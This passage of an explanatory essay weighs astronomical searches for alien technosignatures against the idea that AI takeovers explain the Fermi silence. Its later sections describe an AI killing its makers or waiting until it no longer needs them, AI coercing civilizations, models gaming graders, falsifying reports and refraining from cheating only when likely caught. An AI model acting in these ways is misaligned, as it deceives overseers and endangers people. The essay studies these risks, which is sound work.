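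Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, set tighter limits by treating all the mid-infrared light from 19,617 galaxies as if it might be artificial. Even on that assumption, the typical galaxy could turn at most 1.7 to 2.9% of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat. They also conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies turn 21% or more into heat at around room temperature.

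The second figure comes from a standard rule. If a fraction f of galaxies had such systems, the chance of finding none among N galaxies would be

(1 − f)^N ≈ e^(−fN).

The chance of finding none falls to 5% when fN = 3, so the upper limit on f is 3/N. A limit of 0.016% means that N was about 18,600, which counts only the galaxies too faint in the infrared to contain such a system. The other thousand or so are too bright to rule one out, and any galaxy that had one would be among them. The data therefore allow such systems in about 5% of the sample, although dust is a much better explanation for most of their infrared light.

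Astronomers have to model a galaxy's whole spectrum to separate dust from technology. Swarms of collectors dim the visible light as they add infrared, and the remaining visible light shows how much dust to expect. Curtis and colleagues tested this by adding artificial swarms to the data for their 129 galaxies. In galaxies that had nearly stopped forming stars, they could detect swarms capturing as little as 4 to 5% of the starlight. No swarm was needed to explain the spectrum of any real galaxy, and the typical upper limit for galaxies that had nearly stopped forming stars was below 0.3%. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have swarms that capture a quarter of their light.

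In a galaxy as bright as 30 billion Suns, even 0.3% of the light equals the output of 90 million Suns. Lacki has also pointed out that a civilization might prefer small, dim stars, which are more numerous and last much longer. Since a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light, such a civilization could enclose a large share of the stars while capturing only a small share of the energy.

These surveys provide their clearest evidence against civilizations that fill their own galaxy, use much of its energy and go no farther. They are weaker evidence against expanders that cross between galaxies, because the 3/N rule treats each galaxy as a separate trial, while such an expander would take neighboring galaxies together. In the grabby aliens model, each civilization eventually holds at least 100,000 galaxies, so Huang and colleagues' entire sample could lie in a single region that no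 civilization has reached.

An expander's speed also matters. Half of that sample lies within about 275 million light-years. We could watch an expander that set out from that distance at 0.1c for some 2.5 billion years before it arrived, but one travelling at 0.9c for only about 30 million years. The surveys are therefore good evidence against slow, loud expanders nearby but weak evidence against fast ones.

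They also can't distinguish displacement from limited restraint. A civilization that took every star in a galaxy would look almost the same as one that spared the one star in 10,000 with complex life.

### Swarms around single stars

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, searches for Dyson spheres in the Milky Way. In *Project Hephaistos I*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2022) combined optical and infrared data on about 290 million stars within 16,000 light-years. They found that at most 8 in 10,000 could have a room-temperature Dyson sphere that captures 90% of the star's light. That limit still allows more than 200,000 Dyson spheres among the stars surveyed, mainly because young stars wrapped in dust look similar.

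In 2024 the project examined about 5 million stars within 1,000 light-years and picked out seven candidates. All were red dwarfs, the smallest and most common kind of star. Each gave off extra infrared light equal to 7 to 17% of its output, as if a partial swarm surrounded it. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, confirmed that the stars themselves are ordinary and found no signs of youth, which made leftover dust from planet formation a poor explanation for the extra infrared.

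The extra light might come from dusty galaxies far behind the stars. WISE blurs together anything within about 6 to 12 arcseconds at the relevant wavelengths (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a background galaxy can seem to be part of a star. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) found radio sources close to three of the seven candidates. Their sharper images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) showed that one of these sources was a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

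Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then settled two more cases. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found a background galaxy about an arcsecond from each star and no extra infrared light from the star itself. A swarm that produced the extra heat would fit within about one Earth–Sun distance of its star, far too close for Webb to separate the two. The galaxies appeared at least 200 times farther out than that.

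*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) checked the others against older images. After these studies, the status of the seven candidates is as follows.

| Candidate | Distance in light-years | Extra infrared, as a share of the star's light | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 470 | 8% | Probably contaminated; a radio source almost coincides with the star |
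| B | 690 | 7% | Very probably contaminated; the infrared comes from the position of a radio source |
| C | 720 | 14% | Very probably contaminated; the infrared comes from the position of a faint galaxy |
| D | 690 | 16% | Explained by a background galaxy |
| E | 900 | 8% | Explained by a background galaxy |
| F | 860 | 17% | No contaminant found |
| G | 820 | 13% | Explained by a background galaxy |

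Candidate F is less promising than this suggests. Ren and colleagues' archival checks also found no convincing contaminant for D or E, but Webb then found one for each. The same Webb observing program does not include F. Zackrisson and colleagues think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven candidates.

They also explain why the project underestimated the number of coincidences. The original estimate applied the chance of an alignment, about 12 in a million, only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives about two alignments. But a star might be on that list only because a background galaxy had made it look brighter, so the chance should be applied to all 5 million stars, which gives about 60. Other checks would have caught many of these galaxies, so the true number should be lower, but seven would not be surprising.

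A real swarm would have meant that a civilization within 1,000 light-years was using about a tenth of a star's energy while leaving the Earth alone. That would fit restraint or non-expansion much better than displacement. The absence of a swarm is weaker evidence about conduct, because a civilization might use much less energy than that.

Radio searches have left even more unexamined. In 2018, Jason Wright, Shubham Kanodia and Emily Lubar estimated how much of the possible range of signal directions, frequencies, strengths and timings astronomers had covered. They compared the fraction searched to a large hot tub's worth of water out of all the Earth's oceans. Astronomers would find it hard to distinguish a Galaxy full of hidden hunters from one full of civilizations that seldom broadcast.

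### Small machines near home

Quiet expansion might leave only small probes and, as Ivliev adds in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, traces of small-scale mining. Nobody has found either, but how strongly that counts as evidence against quiet expansion depends on how well people have looked.

The Earth's surface is the only large area that people have examined closely, and the Moon comes next. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed most of it at about a meter per pixel, enough to show a 10-meter probe as a patch of roughly 100 pixels. But the whole Moon takes up about 38 trillion pixels, and a person who checked one square kilometer a minute would need 72 years without a break. In 2020, Adam Lesnikowski, Valentin Bickel and Daniel Angerhausen trained a neural network on what the lunar surface normally looks like, and it flagged the Apollo 15 lander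 as an anomaly. A probe that had been there for a billion years would be harder to find, because impacts might have broken it up or buried it.

In the early 1980s, Francisco Valdes and Robert Freitas photographed the regions near the Moon's orbit where a small object can hold its position relative to the Earth and Moon. They could have seen objects a few meters across in the most stable of these regions, but found none. Orbits around the Sun that a probe might share with the Earth have received much less attention.

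In the asteroid belt, even a large probe would be invisible from Earth. A dark object there must be roughly 250 meters across for the Rubin Observatory in Chile, one of the most powerful survey telescopes, to detect it in a single exposure. A 10-meter probe would be about 600 times too faint. Spacecraft have flown close to only a couple of dozen of the more than one million cataloged asteroids. Even if a telescope did detect a probe, it would record a point of light that looked like any other small asteroid.

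Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a small probe is parked somewhere in the Solar System. If searches have covered 1% of the places where it could be, and found nothing, the chance falls only to

(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5) = 49.7%.

After a search of 90% of those places, it would fall to 9%, and Ivliev's inference that no probes are here would be fairly strong. Current evidence strongly suggests that no one has openly settled the inner Solar System or mined it on a large scale, but it barely lowers the chance that one dormant machine is here.

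### Visitors from other stars

Astronomers have confirmed three objects passing through the Solar System from interstellar space. The first, 'Oumuamua, appeared in 2017. It sped up slightly as it left, without a visible tail, and Shmuel Bialy and Avi Loeb suggested that sunlight might be pushing a thin artificial sail. Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman later showed that hydrogen escaping from water ice could provide the same push. A search with the Green Bank radio telescope found no narrow-band signals from 'Oumuamua, though it would have detected a transmitter of less than a tenth of a watt. The second object, 2I/Borisov, looked like an ordinary comet.

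The third, 3I/ATLAS, arrived in July 2025. Loeb again said it might be technology, citing its path and some unusual chemistry. But it had a cloud of gas and dust, and telescopes detected carbon dioxide, water and cyanide, all of which occur in comets. NASA described it as a comet in November 2025. The Allen Telescope Array in California found no radio transmitter stronger than about 10 to 110 watts. In December, the Green Bank telescope found none stronger than about a tenth of a watt, which is less than a mobile phone can transmit.

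A natural origin explains all three objects much better than an artificial one. The radio results are weaker evidence for this than their sensitivity suggests, because the searches would have missed a probe that wasn't transmitting towards us at the time. We can also learn almost nothing from three comets or comet-like bodies about how anyone treats weaker agents.

The same is true of unidentified aerial phenomena, the official term for unexplained sightings. A NASA-appointed panel reported in 2023 that it had found no reason to conclude that any were extraterrestrial, and that poor data made many impossible to resolve. In 2024 the Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office reviewed US government investigations since 1945 and found no evidence that any had confirmed extraterrestrial technology.

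### Arcs across the sky

If expanders change the look of their territory only subtly, which Hanson and colleagues consider possible, astronomers could search for the territory's edges instead of its heat. The territory of a civilization that expands equally in all directions would appear as a disk in our sky. The disk's edge would be incomplete where the territory had met a neighbor's, so the sky should contain many long circular arcs.

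The arcs should be large. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the largest disk in the sky would be between 8 and 52 degrees across for the middle half of the model's simulated civilizations, compared with half a degree for the full Moon. With 12 hard steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, at least a quarter of the civilizations would see no disk. But subtle expanders could also be slower than this, and the sky would then hold more arcs.

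A search would need to compare the galaxies on either side of a possible edge without knowing which property had changed. It would also produce false alarms. In 2010, Vahe Gurzadyan and Roger Penrose reported rings in the background radiation from the Big Bang, and other groups soon found similar rings in simulated skies that contained only random variation. An arc would be much more convincing if it were part of a sphere and the same change appeared everywhere inside that sphere.

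### What the evidence can separate

| Observation | Displacement | Elimination | Restraint | Non-expansion | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys have found no galaxy that needs large-scale waste heat to explain it | Counts against slow, loud expanders nearby; weak against fast ones | Says little, since killers may build little | Counts against protectors who exploit lifeless systems on a large scale | Expected | Expected |
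| No confirmed Dyson sphere among the Hephaistos candidates | Counts against heavy industry around nearby stars | Says little | Counts weakly against large works nearby | Expected if civilizations use little energy | Expected |
| No open settlement of the Earth or the inner Solar System | Nobody has displaced us yet | Any killers have not reached us, or are waiting | Expected | Expected | Expected |
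| No small artifact found, after a very incomplete search | Says little | Counts very weakly against a resident killer | Counts very weakly against resident observers | Expected | Expected |
| Three apparently natural interstellar visitors | Says almost nothing | Says almost nothing | Says almost nothing | Says almost nothing | Expected |

The last two columns are nearly identical, and a well-run zoo that also left lifeless systems alone would produce the same observations, so none of these results distinguishes it from an empty galaxy. The survivors' problem also applies to the row on settlement, since nobody could observe the opposite from a planet that an expander had dismantled.

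Finding an inert probe in the Solar System would change the evidence more than any other likely discovery. It would show that someone had reached us without taking over, which would rule out the view that no one capable of reaching us ever arose. If the probe had arrived two billion years ago carrying only instruments, it would also count against the existence of civilizations that attack at the first sign of life. It would not prove restraint, because its makers might have died out before there was anything here that they wanted. A network of working machines that could have interfered with us but hadn't would be much better evidence that their makers had shown restraint, at least so far.

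A single sterilized planetary system would be evidence that a stronger agent had eliminated its inhabitants only if we could rule out natural disasters and self-destruction. If several civilizations had died in order of their distance from a single point, leaving their planets intact and their resources unused, their deaths would be hard to explain unless another agent had killed them.

The clearest evidence for a mixed policy of taking resources but sparing life would be a region of the Milky Way where waste heat revealed collectors around nearly every lifeless star, but around none of the stars whose planets had oxygen-rich air. If collectors surrounded both kinds of star, the heat would point to displacement. Astronomers could distinguish the two cases only within our own Galaxy, because they can measure the heat of distant galaxies but can't yet tell which of their planets have life.

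## Whether AI takeovers could explain the silence

Astronomers have found neither pattern, and some writers take this as a sign that AI is usually deadly. They think civilizations build AI, lose control of it and die before they reach another star. Others reply that an AI strong enough to defeat its makers would itself spread through space, and that we should be able to see it. They take the empty sky as a sign that AI usually doesn't destroy its makers.

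### AI as the Great Filter

Garrett (2024) argues in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that superintelligence may arrive within a few decades, because progress in AI depends mainly on data and computing power. Self-sufficient settlements on other planets could take centuries, because energy and material needs and the harshness of space slow the work. Garrett expects other civilizations to develop superintelligence before such settlements too. If disaster followed, they would have no settlement elsewhere that might survive and learn from it.

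The disaster could come in two ways. Before AI becomes superintelligent, rival groups may use it as a weapon, and its rapid decisions could turn a dispute into a nuclear war that destroys both machines and people. Later, a superintelligence may decide that biological beings take up too much energy and space, and kill them, perhaps with an engineered virus. The killing would be deliberate, but the motive would be closer to displacing them than to fearing a rival. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, since an AI would gain little from bodies that need so much upkeep.

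On this account, a civilization sends out detectable radio signals for only 100 to 200 years. Garrett's optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation give one new civilization per century in the Galaxy, so the number detectable at any time is

N = 0.01 × L,

where L is the detectable lifetime in years. That gives one or two civilizations, which radio searches could easily have missed.

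But the radio silence is also consistent with much longer lifetimes. Rahvar and Rouhani (2026), in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, put the limit at about 5,000 years on optimistic assumptions about life and intelligence. At Garrett's rate, a lifetime that long would mean 50 civilizations existing at the same time. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, modelled the chance that we would have received a signal during our own space age. Even with many habitable planets, the median chance was below 42% across a wide range of settings. It was below 6% if life usually takes about 4.5 billion years to reach space, as it did here. A civilization could also outlive a short detectable phase. *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025) argues that accelerating technology shrinks the window in which we could detect a civilization, and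 a civilization might outgrow the technology we search for.

A French news article, *Pourquoi le silence des extraterrestres pourrait être dû à l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), credits a team of researchers with simulations showing that AI cuts civilizations short. But the paper it links to, Garrett's in *Acta Astronautica*, has one author and contains no simulation. Universe Today's *Which Types of Civilizations Collapse and Which Can Endure?* describes a 2026 simulation by Blanco and colleagues of ten possible futures for humanity, each run 200 times over 1,000 years. Depending on the future, civilization was technologically active for between 38% and 100% of its lifespan, so it often recovered after a collapse. Garrett's filter would also have to stop civilizations that recover.

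To explain the silence, AI takeovers would also have to prevent expansion almost every time. If one new civilization arose per century for 5 billion years, there would have been 50 million. For at least an even chance that none of them led to a visible expansion, each must have had no more than about a 1 in 72 million chance of doing so. Killing an AI's makers doesn't prevent expansion if the machines can expand without them. Garrett accepts that a machine civilization would be especially well suited to space travel and might spread through the Galaxy, and takes the absence of such civilizations as further evidence of a filter. But the paper gives a much better explanation for the makers' deaths than for the machines' failure to expand.

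### Why we should see the AI

Hanson made this objection in a parenthesis long before Garrett's paper. He said the disaster that stops civilizations from using the resources we see can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, because we should see one. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* (2015) quotes the remark and argues that an AI that overthrows its makers and spreads has become "expanding, lasting life", which the Great Filter is supposed to prevent. The more confident we are that the filter stops most civilizations like ours, the less we should expect such AIs to be the cause. If we are confident instead that civilizations like ours usually produce such AIs, then very few can have reached our stage, so most of the filter must be behind us.

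*Beware general visible prey* (Hanson, 2015) quotes the science fiction writer Charles Stross making a related point. A filter in our future has to prevent colonization between planets, but it need not work against life at all. Stross compared such a filter to a cloud of orbiting debris that traps everyone on the ground. By this standard, an AI that killed everyone on Earth and then launched probes would not be a filter.

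Stuart Armstrong's *the great filter is early or ai is hard* argues that AI could easily colonize the universe once someone has developed it, so the filter must strike before a civilization develops AI. If AI is easy to develop, we may be about to build it, so the filter must lie in our past. The faster AI improves on Earth, the less plausible it becomes that AI is hard to develop, and the more Armstrong's argument favors an early filter.

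Commenters found several gaps in this argument. Civilizations might die just before they would have built AI. But they probably discover technologies in different orders, so the fatal technology would have to come before AI in nearly every civilization. Perhaps nothing that copies itself can survive the trip between stars. An AI could then kill its makers and remain invisible from Earth. Others questioned whether an AI that could spread to other stars would do so, since it might have no interest in leaving home.

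The argument from our place among observers, which some people use to support AI as the explanation, doesn't account for the silence. One commenter on *ai x risk is a possible solution to the fermi paradox* reasons that if conscious beings usually succeeded in spreading conscious life, we would be surprisingly early, so they probably don't succeed. That might be a reason to fear for our descendants, but machines with no conscious minds could fill a galaxy without contradicting the argument, and their waste heat would still be visible.

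### Would it want to expand?

The main reason to expect expansion is that more resources help with most goals. An AI that wants to prove theorems can use more computers, and one that wants to protect a single object can use more guards and spare parts. Neither has to care about stars for their own sake. This idea is called instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Arguments about takeover often rely on it. Carlsmith observes in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that in AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of the danger, humans and AIs both aspire to an extreme degree of control over the universe.

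An AI with a modest goal can still expand without limit. Suppose it wants only to preserve one record, and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being lost. With m copies, the chance of losing them all is 1/2ᵐ, which is about 1 in 1,000 for ten copies and 1 in a million for 20. Each further copy still helps a little, so an AI that gives up nothing by making copies would never stop. If each copy instead carries a one in a million risk of ruining the whole project, perhaps by turning into a rival, the AI should stop at 19. Whether an AI stays small depends both on how much it wants and on what it loses, by its own standards, when it expands.

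So an AI with a bounded goal could take over its planet and go no farther. But this explains the silence only if nearly every AI that defeated its makers did the same. Most goals are also easier to reconcile with staying on one planet than with letting someone else expand. An AI that needs only one planet may still send machines beyond it to stop a distant rival from later taking it.

If nuclear wars started by hasty AI decisions destroyed almost every civilization early on, nobody would be left to expand, which could explain the silence. But AI would then have made an old danger worse without ever taking over, so this explanation gives no evidence about how an AI that did take over would treat weaker agents.

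The remaining possibility is an AI that can kill its makers but can't replace them. Computers need power stations, chip factories, mines and repairs. If an AI released a virus while people still ran all of these, the AI would stop working soon after they died. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* accepts that AI might destroy a civilization at this stage, but argues that once AI can run industry by itself, it is hard to explain why nobody sends out even quiet probes. An AI that planned well and wanted to survive would wait until it no longer needed people. So if a civilization died at this stage, the cause would more likely be an AI that was careless or indifferent to its own survival, or people who used AI as a weapon. It seems unlikely that tens of millions of civilizations would die this way without one of them building an AI patient enough to wait.

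### What training has produced so far

These arguments assume goals for the AI, but its goals will depend largely on training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. The model may learn to do the task, but it may also learn to work out what the grader will reward and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

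To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, set the grader against other authorities. They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that its grader preferred a certain coding style while its developers preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

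grader gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it) − (how often it uses the style when the grader prefers the opposite).

If the rates were 80% and 30%, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed its developers would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research applied this to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap stayed small. The late version's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. One test required it to break a promise to a supervisor to finish a task, and another pressured it to falsify reports to a regulator. To check the method, the team measured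 a model trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its gap was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect.

To explain why such traits spread, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate by the end of training if the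 tasks are varied enough.

A trait can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form,

change in the trait's average = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where z is the trait, w is success, w̄ is average success, and Cov measures how far the two rise and fall together. Suppose a model tries to acquire extra resources in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%. If training copied behavior in proportion to success, the share would rise to 11.8% after one round and pass half after 13 rounds, even if the grader never looked at resources. In the paper's own toy experiment, an unrewarded trait rose when it went along with quality and fell when it went against it. A trait that never appeared could not spread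 at all.

So training could produce a drive for resources by accident, but these experiments measured coding style and honesty. A model that seeks a high score on its current task has no use for another star's resources. It would have a reason to protect the machine that records its scores, seize control of the people who could change it, and gather resources to defend it only if its goal extended far into the future and called for either ever more reward or ever greater certainty of keeping it. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers models that please the grader in order to gain influence for some other purpose. These would be much more worrying than models that seek approval for its own sake, but the method can't distinguish between the two.

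Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* considers it quite plausible that an AI's unintended motives will take few resources to satisfy, and names reward-seeking as the leading candidate. Developers could then satisfy those motives while the AI behaves safely, which would leave it less to gain by overthrowing them. An AI like that might never expand, but its good behavior could depend on who is stronger. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat on a coding test but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. That reason would disappear if such a model became too powerful for anyone to catch.

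### The domination argument

*Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* treats an AI that defeats its makers as one that would expand through space. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 forum post, instead treats such an AI as what prevents expansion. Its author thinks only two explanations of the silence are plausible: humanity is first, or something reliably stops civilizations like ours from altering space on a large scale.

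The post argues that it is easy to defend the claim that humanity is early, but much harder to defend the claim that it is first. It therefore proposes a reason that earlier civilizations stayed small. Industry on a galactic scale would require enormous amounts of computation for design, robotics and planning. Anyone with that much computation would build AGI first, because AGI brings benefits sooner than expanding into space does. Since biological civilizations would be very unlikely to keep themselves small for long, the post concludes that AGI must keep them small.

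An AI could keep a civilization from expanding by eradication, persuasion or coercion. Persuasion would have to convince everyone permanently. Eradication would require an AI that chose both to kill its makers and to stay small, which fits fewer sets of values. The author finds coercion most plausible, because an AI could have many different reasons to regard open-ended expansion as dangerous or immoral, and any of them could lead it to suppress expansion. The author concludes that people who hope to build AI that helps humans pursue their own ambitions bear a heavy burden of proof, and that making the coercion humane may be a more realistic aim.

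The argument's first step is wrong, because humanity doesn't have to be first. Other civilizations may already be expanding but not yet be visible to us, as in the grabby aliens model. In that case, some civilizations would have spread across large regions of space, and no universal force would have stopped them.

Civilizations may also be too rare for any such force to be needed. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that they are rare, close to Sandberg and colleagues' starting figure for our being alone in the Galaxy. Suppose also that if they are common, there is a 1% chance that AI always keeps them small, and that otherwise we would have seen someone. After we take the silence into account, the chance of universal domination is

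0.005 / (0.5 + 0.005) = 1%.

Someone who was 99% sure that civilizations are common would get 50% instead. The silence is therefore strong evidence for domination only for people who were already confident that civilizations are common.

A reply to the post points out that we don't see traces of AI civilizations either. An AI able to control a whole civilization could presumably expand, so every dominating AI must also restrain itself. The author answers that a dominant AI is more likely than a biological population to have consistent long-run preferences and enforce them, so a single preference for a small footprint would explain the behavior of both. This is a fair answer for one civilization, but it doesn't explain why AIs that arose separately would share the preference, so Hart's objection to explanations from motive still applies. The same reply suggests that AIs might destroy themselves,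 stay small to hide from others, or become so efficient that they need little, but any of these could also be true of an AI that had never dominated anyone.

An AI that thought expansion was dangerous would also have reason to prevent it elsewhere. To do that, it would have to send machines to other stars, which would make it something like Vinding's quiet ruler. So the AI that the post describes as most plausible, one that coerces its makers because it fears what expansion leads to, would be among the least likely to leave its neighbors alone.

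### What the silence implies about takeover

Let M be the number of civilizations that reached our stage near enough and early enough for us to have seen what followed. Each has a chance t of losing control to its AI. If it does, the AI has a chance a of expanding visibly, and if it doesn't, the civilization has a chance b of doing so. If their fates are independent, the chance that we see nothing is roughly

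exp(−M × [ta + (1 − t)b]).

When a and b are equal, t drops out, and the silence gives no evidence about takeover, no matter how many civilizations there were. An AI that helped its makers build Dyson spheres would be just as visible as one that had killed them.

Hanson's objection counts against takeover only if rebel AIs expand more readily than civilizations that keep control. Suppose M = 100, and the chance of expanding is a = 10% for rebel AIs and b = 0.1% for civilizations that keep control. Silence is then about 2,750 times as likely if 10% of civilizations lose control as if 90% do. If the values of a and b are swapped, which is roughly what the domination argument assumes, silence is more likely at the 90% rate, by the same factor. With M = 0.3, the likelihoods differ by only about 2% in both cases. We don't know M, or which of a and b is larger.

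If M is close to zero because civilizations are rare, the danger on Earth could be of any size. *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter* gives an example in which a planet has a 1 in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of surviving the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be silent because intelligent life is so rare, but a civilization like ours would still have a 90% chance of being lost.

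*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues, more reassuringly, that unless humanity is unique, some unknown limit must stop growth within the next five to seven powers of ten, so we needn't worry much about indifferent machines whose consumption grows without bound. But an AI could do a great deal of harm below that limit. If the growth is in energy use, an AI could take all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, leaving none for crops, after growing only about four powers of ten beyond what humanity uses now. The Earth already turns most of that sunlight into heat, so an astronomer around another star looking for waste heat would notice almost nothing.

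## Why an AI built on Earth might or might not spare weaker agents

If an AI could take all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, people would keep their share only if the AI had a reason to leave it to them. Explanations of the Fermi paradox mostly concern civilizations that meet in space as strangers. Some of the assumptions in these explanations also hold for an AI and the people who built it, but others don't.

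### Makers are not strangers

An AI built on Earth is certain to encounter people because it starts on their planet, and its first mines and power stations would have to share that planet with them. In the grabby aliens model, by contrast, an expander might take over a million galaxies without finding anyone alive in them. The AI's makers are also safer for as long as it needs them to run its industry, a protection that aliens around another star never have.

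Makers can also be more dangerous to an AI than strangers. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks an AI would find it easier to take people apart for their materials than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. Makers therefore have a high p in the inequality for preemptive strikes, and c is low because they are nearby.

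Carl Shulman replied in a comment on the essay that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, and that the guards would use little energy compared with the person's body. If Shulman is right, people are in most danger from an AI strong enough to attack them but still too weak to guard them.

Unlike an alien probe, whose values would owe nothing to humans, an AI built on Earth learns from human writing, and its developers reward it for behavior that people approve of. This might leave it with some concern for people, but it might also leave it with harmful wishes about them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt gives about an 8% chance that an AI that had taken over would kill many people because it actively wanted to, or wanted to alter them so much that they would effectively cease to exist.

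A commenter on Soares's essay thinks training on human culture might give an AI respect for the boundaries of other beings, including octopus people as well as humans. Such an AI would leave existing civilizations alone but see no need to create new ones. It could still use up lifeless planets.

### What it costs to leave the Earth lit

Light from the Sun spreads out over a sphere whose radius is the distance d to the Earth. The Earth blocks a disk of radius r, so the share of the light it intercepts is

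πr² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors inside the Earth's orbit would have to leave a gap that followed the planet. If it left no gap, the collectors' waste heat might still keep the Earth warm, but plants can't grow on infrared light.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, gives the same fraction and adds that keeping people alive need not take that much. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

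Keeping people alive might also require an AI to build more slowly at first, because very fast industrial growth could boil the oceans or wreck the climate. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates that it would reduce the resources the AI could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

A rough calculation supports this. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, a ship leaving today at nearly the speed of light could reach only galaxies now within about 16.5 billion light-years. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year. Volume grows as the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses about 3 / 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the reachable volume.

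The AI might also want the Sun's matter. *On eating the Sun* (2025) calls the Sun the most "nutritious" thing reasonably close to us, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. A computer's maximum speed and memory depend on its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. An AI that wanted to turn the Sun into computers would give up far more by leaving it shining than by leaving a gap in a shell of solar collectors.

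The AI could instead dismantle the Sun and light the Earth with lamps. Perfectly efficient lamps powered by hydrogen fusion would use a little over 20 trillionths of the Sun's mass to replace the Earth's sunlight for 5 billion years. The AI would also have to keep enough mass inside the Earth's orbit to hold the planet in place, but that mass could consist of computers.

| What the AI gives up | As a share of nearby resources | As a share of larger resources |
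|---|---|---|
| Energy for 8 billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output | Negligible |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | Negligible |
| The Earth's own material | About half the mass of the four rocky planets | Negligible |
| The whole Sun | Nearly all the mass in the Solar System | 1 star in 100 billion in the Galaxy |
| One month of growth | Possibly a large share of the first year's growth | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe |

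An AI that plans on the scale of galaxies loses almost nothing by sparing the Earth, but one that cares mainly about the next few years, or never expects to leave the Solar System, might lose a great deal.

### A low price is not a reason to pay it

Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't give up even a tiny amount of resources for something it doesn't want. He compares the Sun's light to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, who had about $170 billion. The fraction of sunlight that reaches the Earth, applied to that fortune, is $77.18. Arnault would hardly notice losing $77, but he won't send it to you for that reason alone. Similarly, an AI that uses all the light it can collect will have slightly less for what it wants if it leaves some for the Earth.

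Some people hope that humanity could get its sunlight through trade. They cite the law of comparative advantage, which says that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 of its buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works for only 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

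The law of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, and assumes that both countries continue to exist either way. Suppose Freedonia could replace Sylvania's workers with its own. Freedonia's workers would make 75 hot dogs in the 45 hours that Sylvania's workers take to make 45, and Freedonia could keep them all. An AI that can build better workers out of the sunlight and materials that humans use is in Freedonia's position. Yudkowsky compares this to horses, which people could still send to the glue factory once cars had replaced them.

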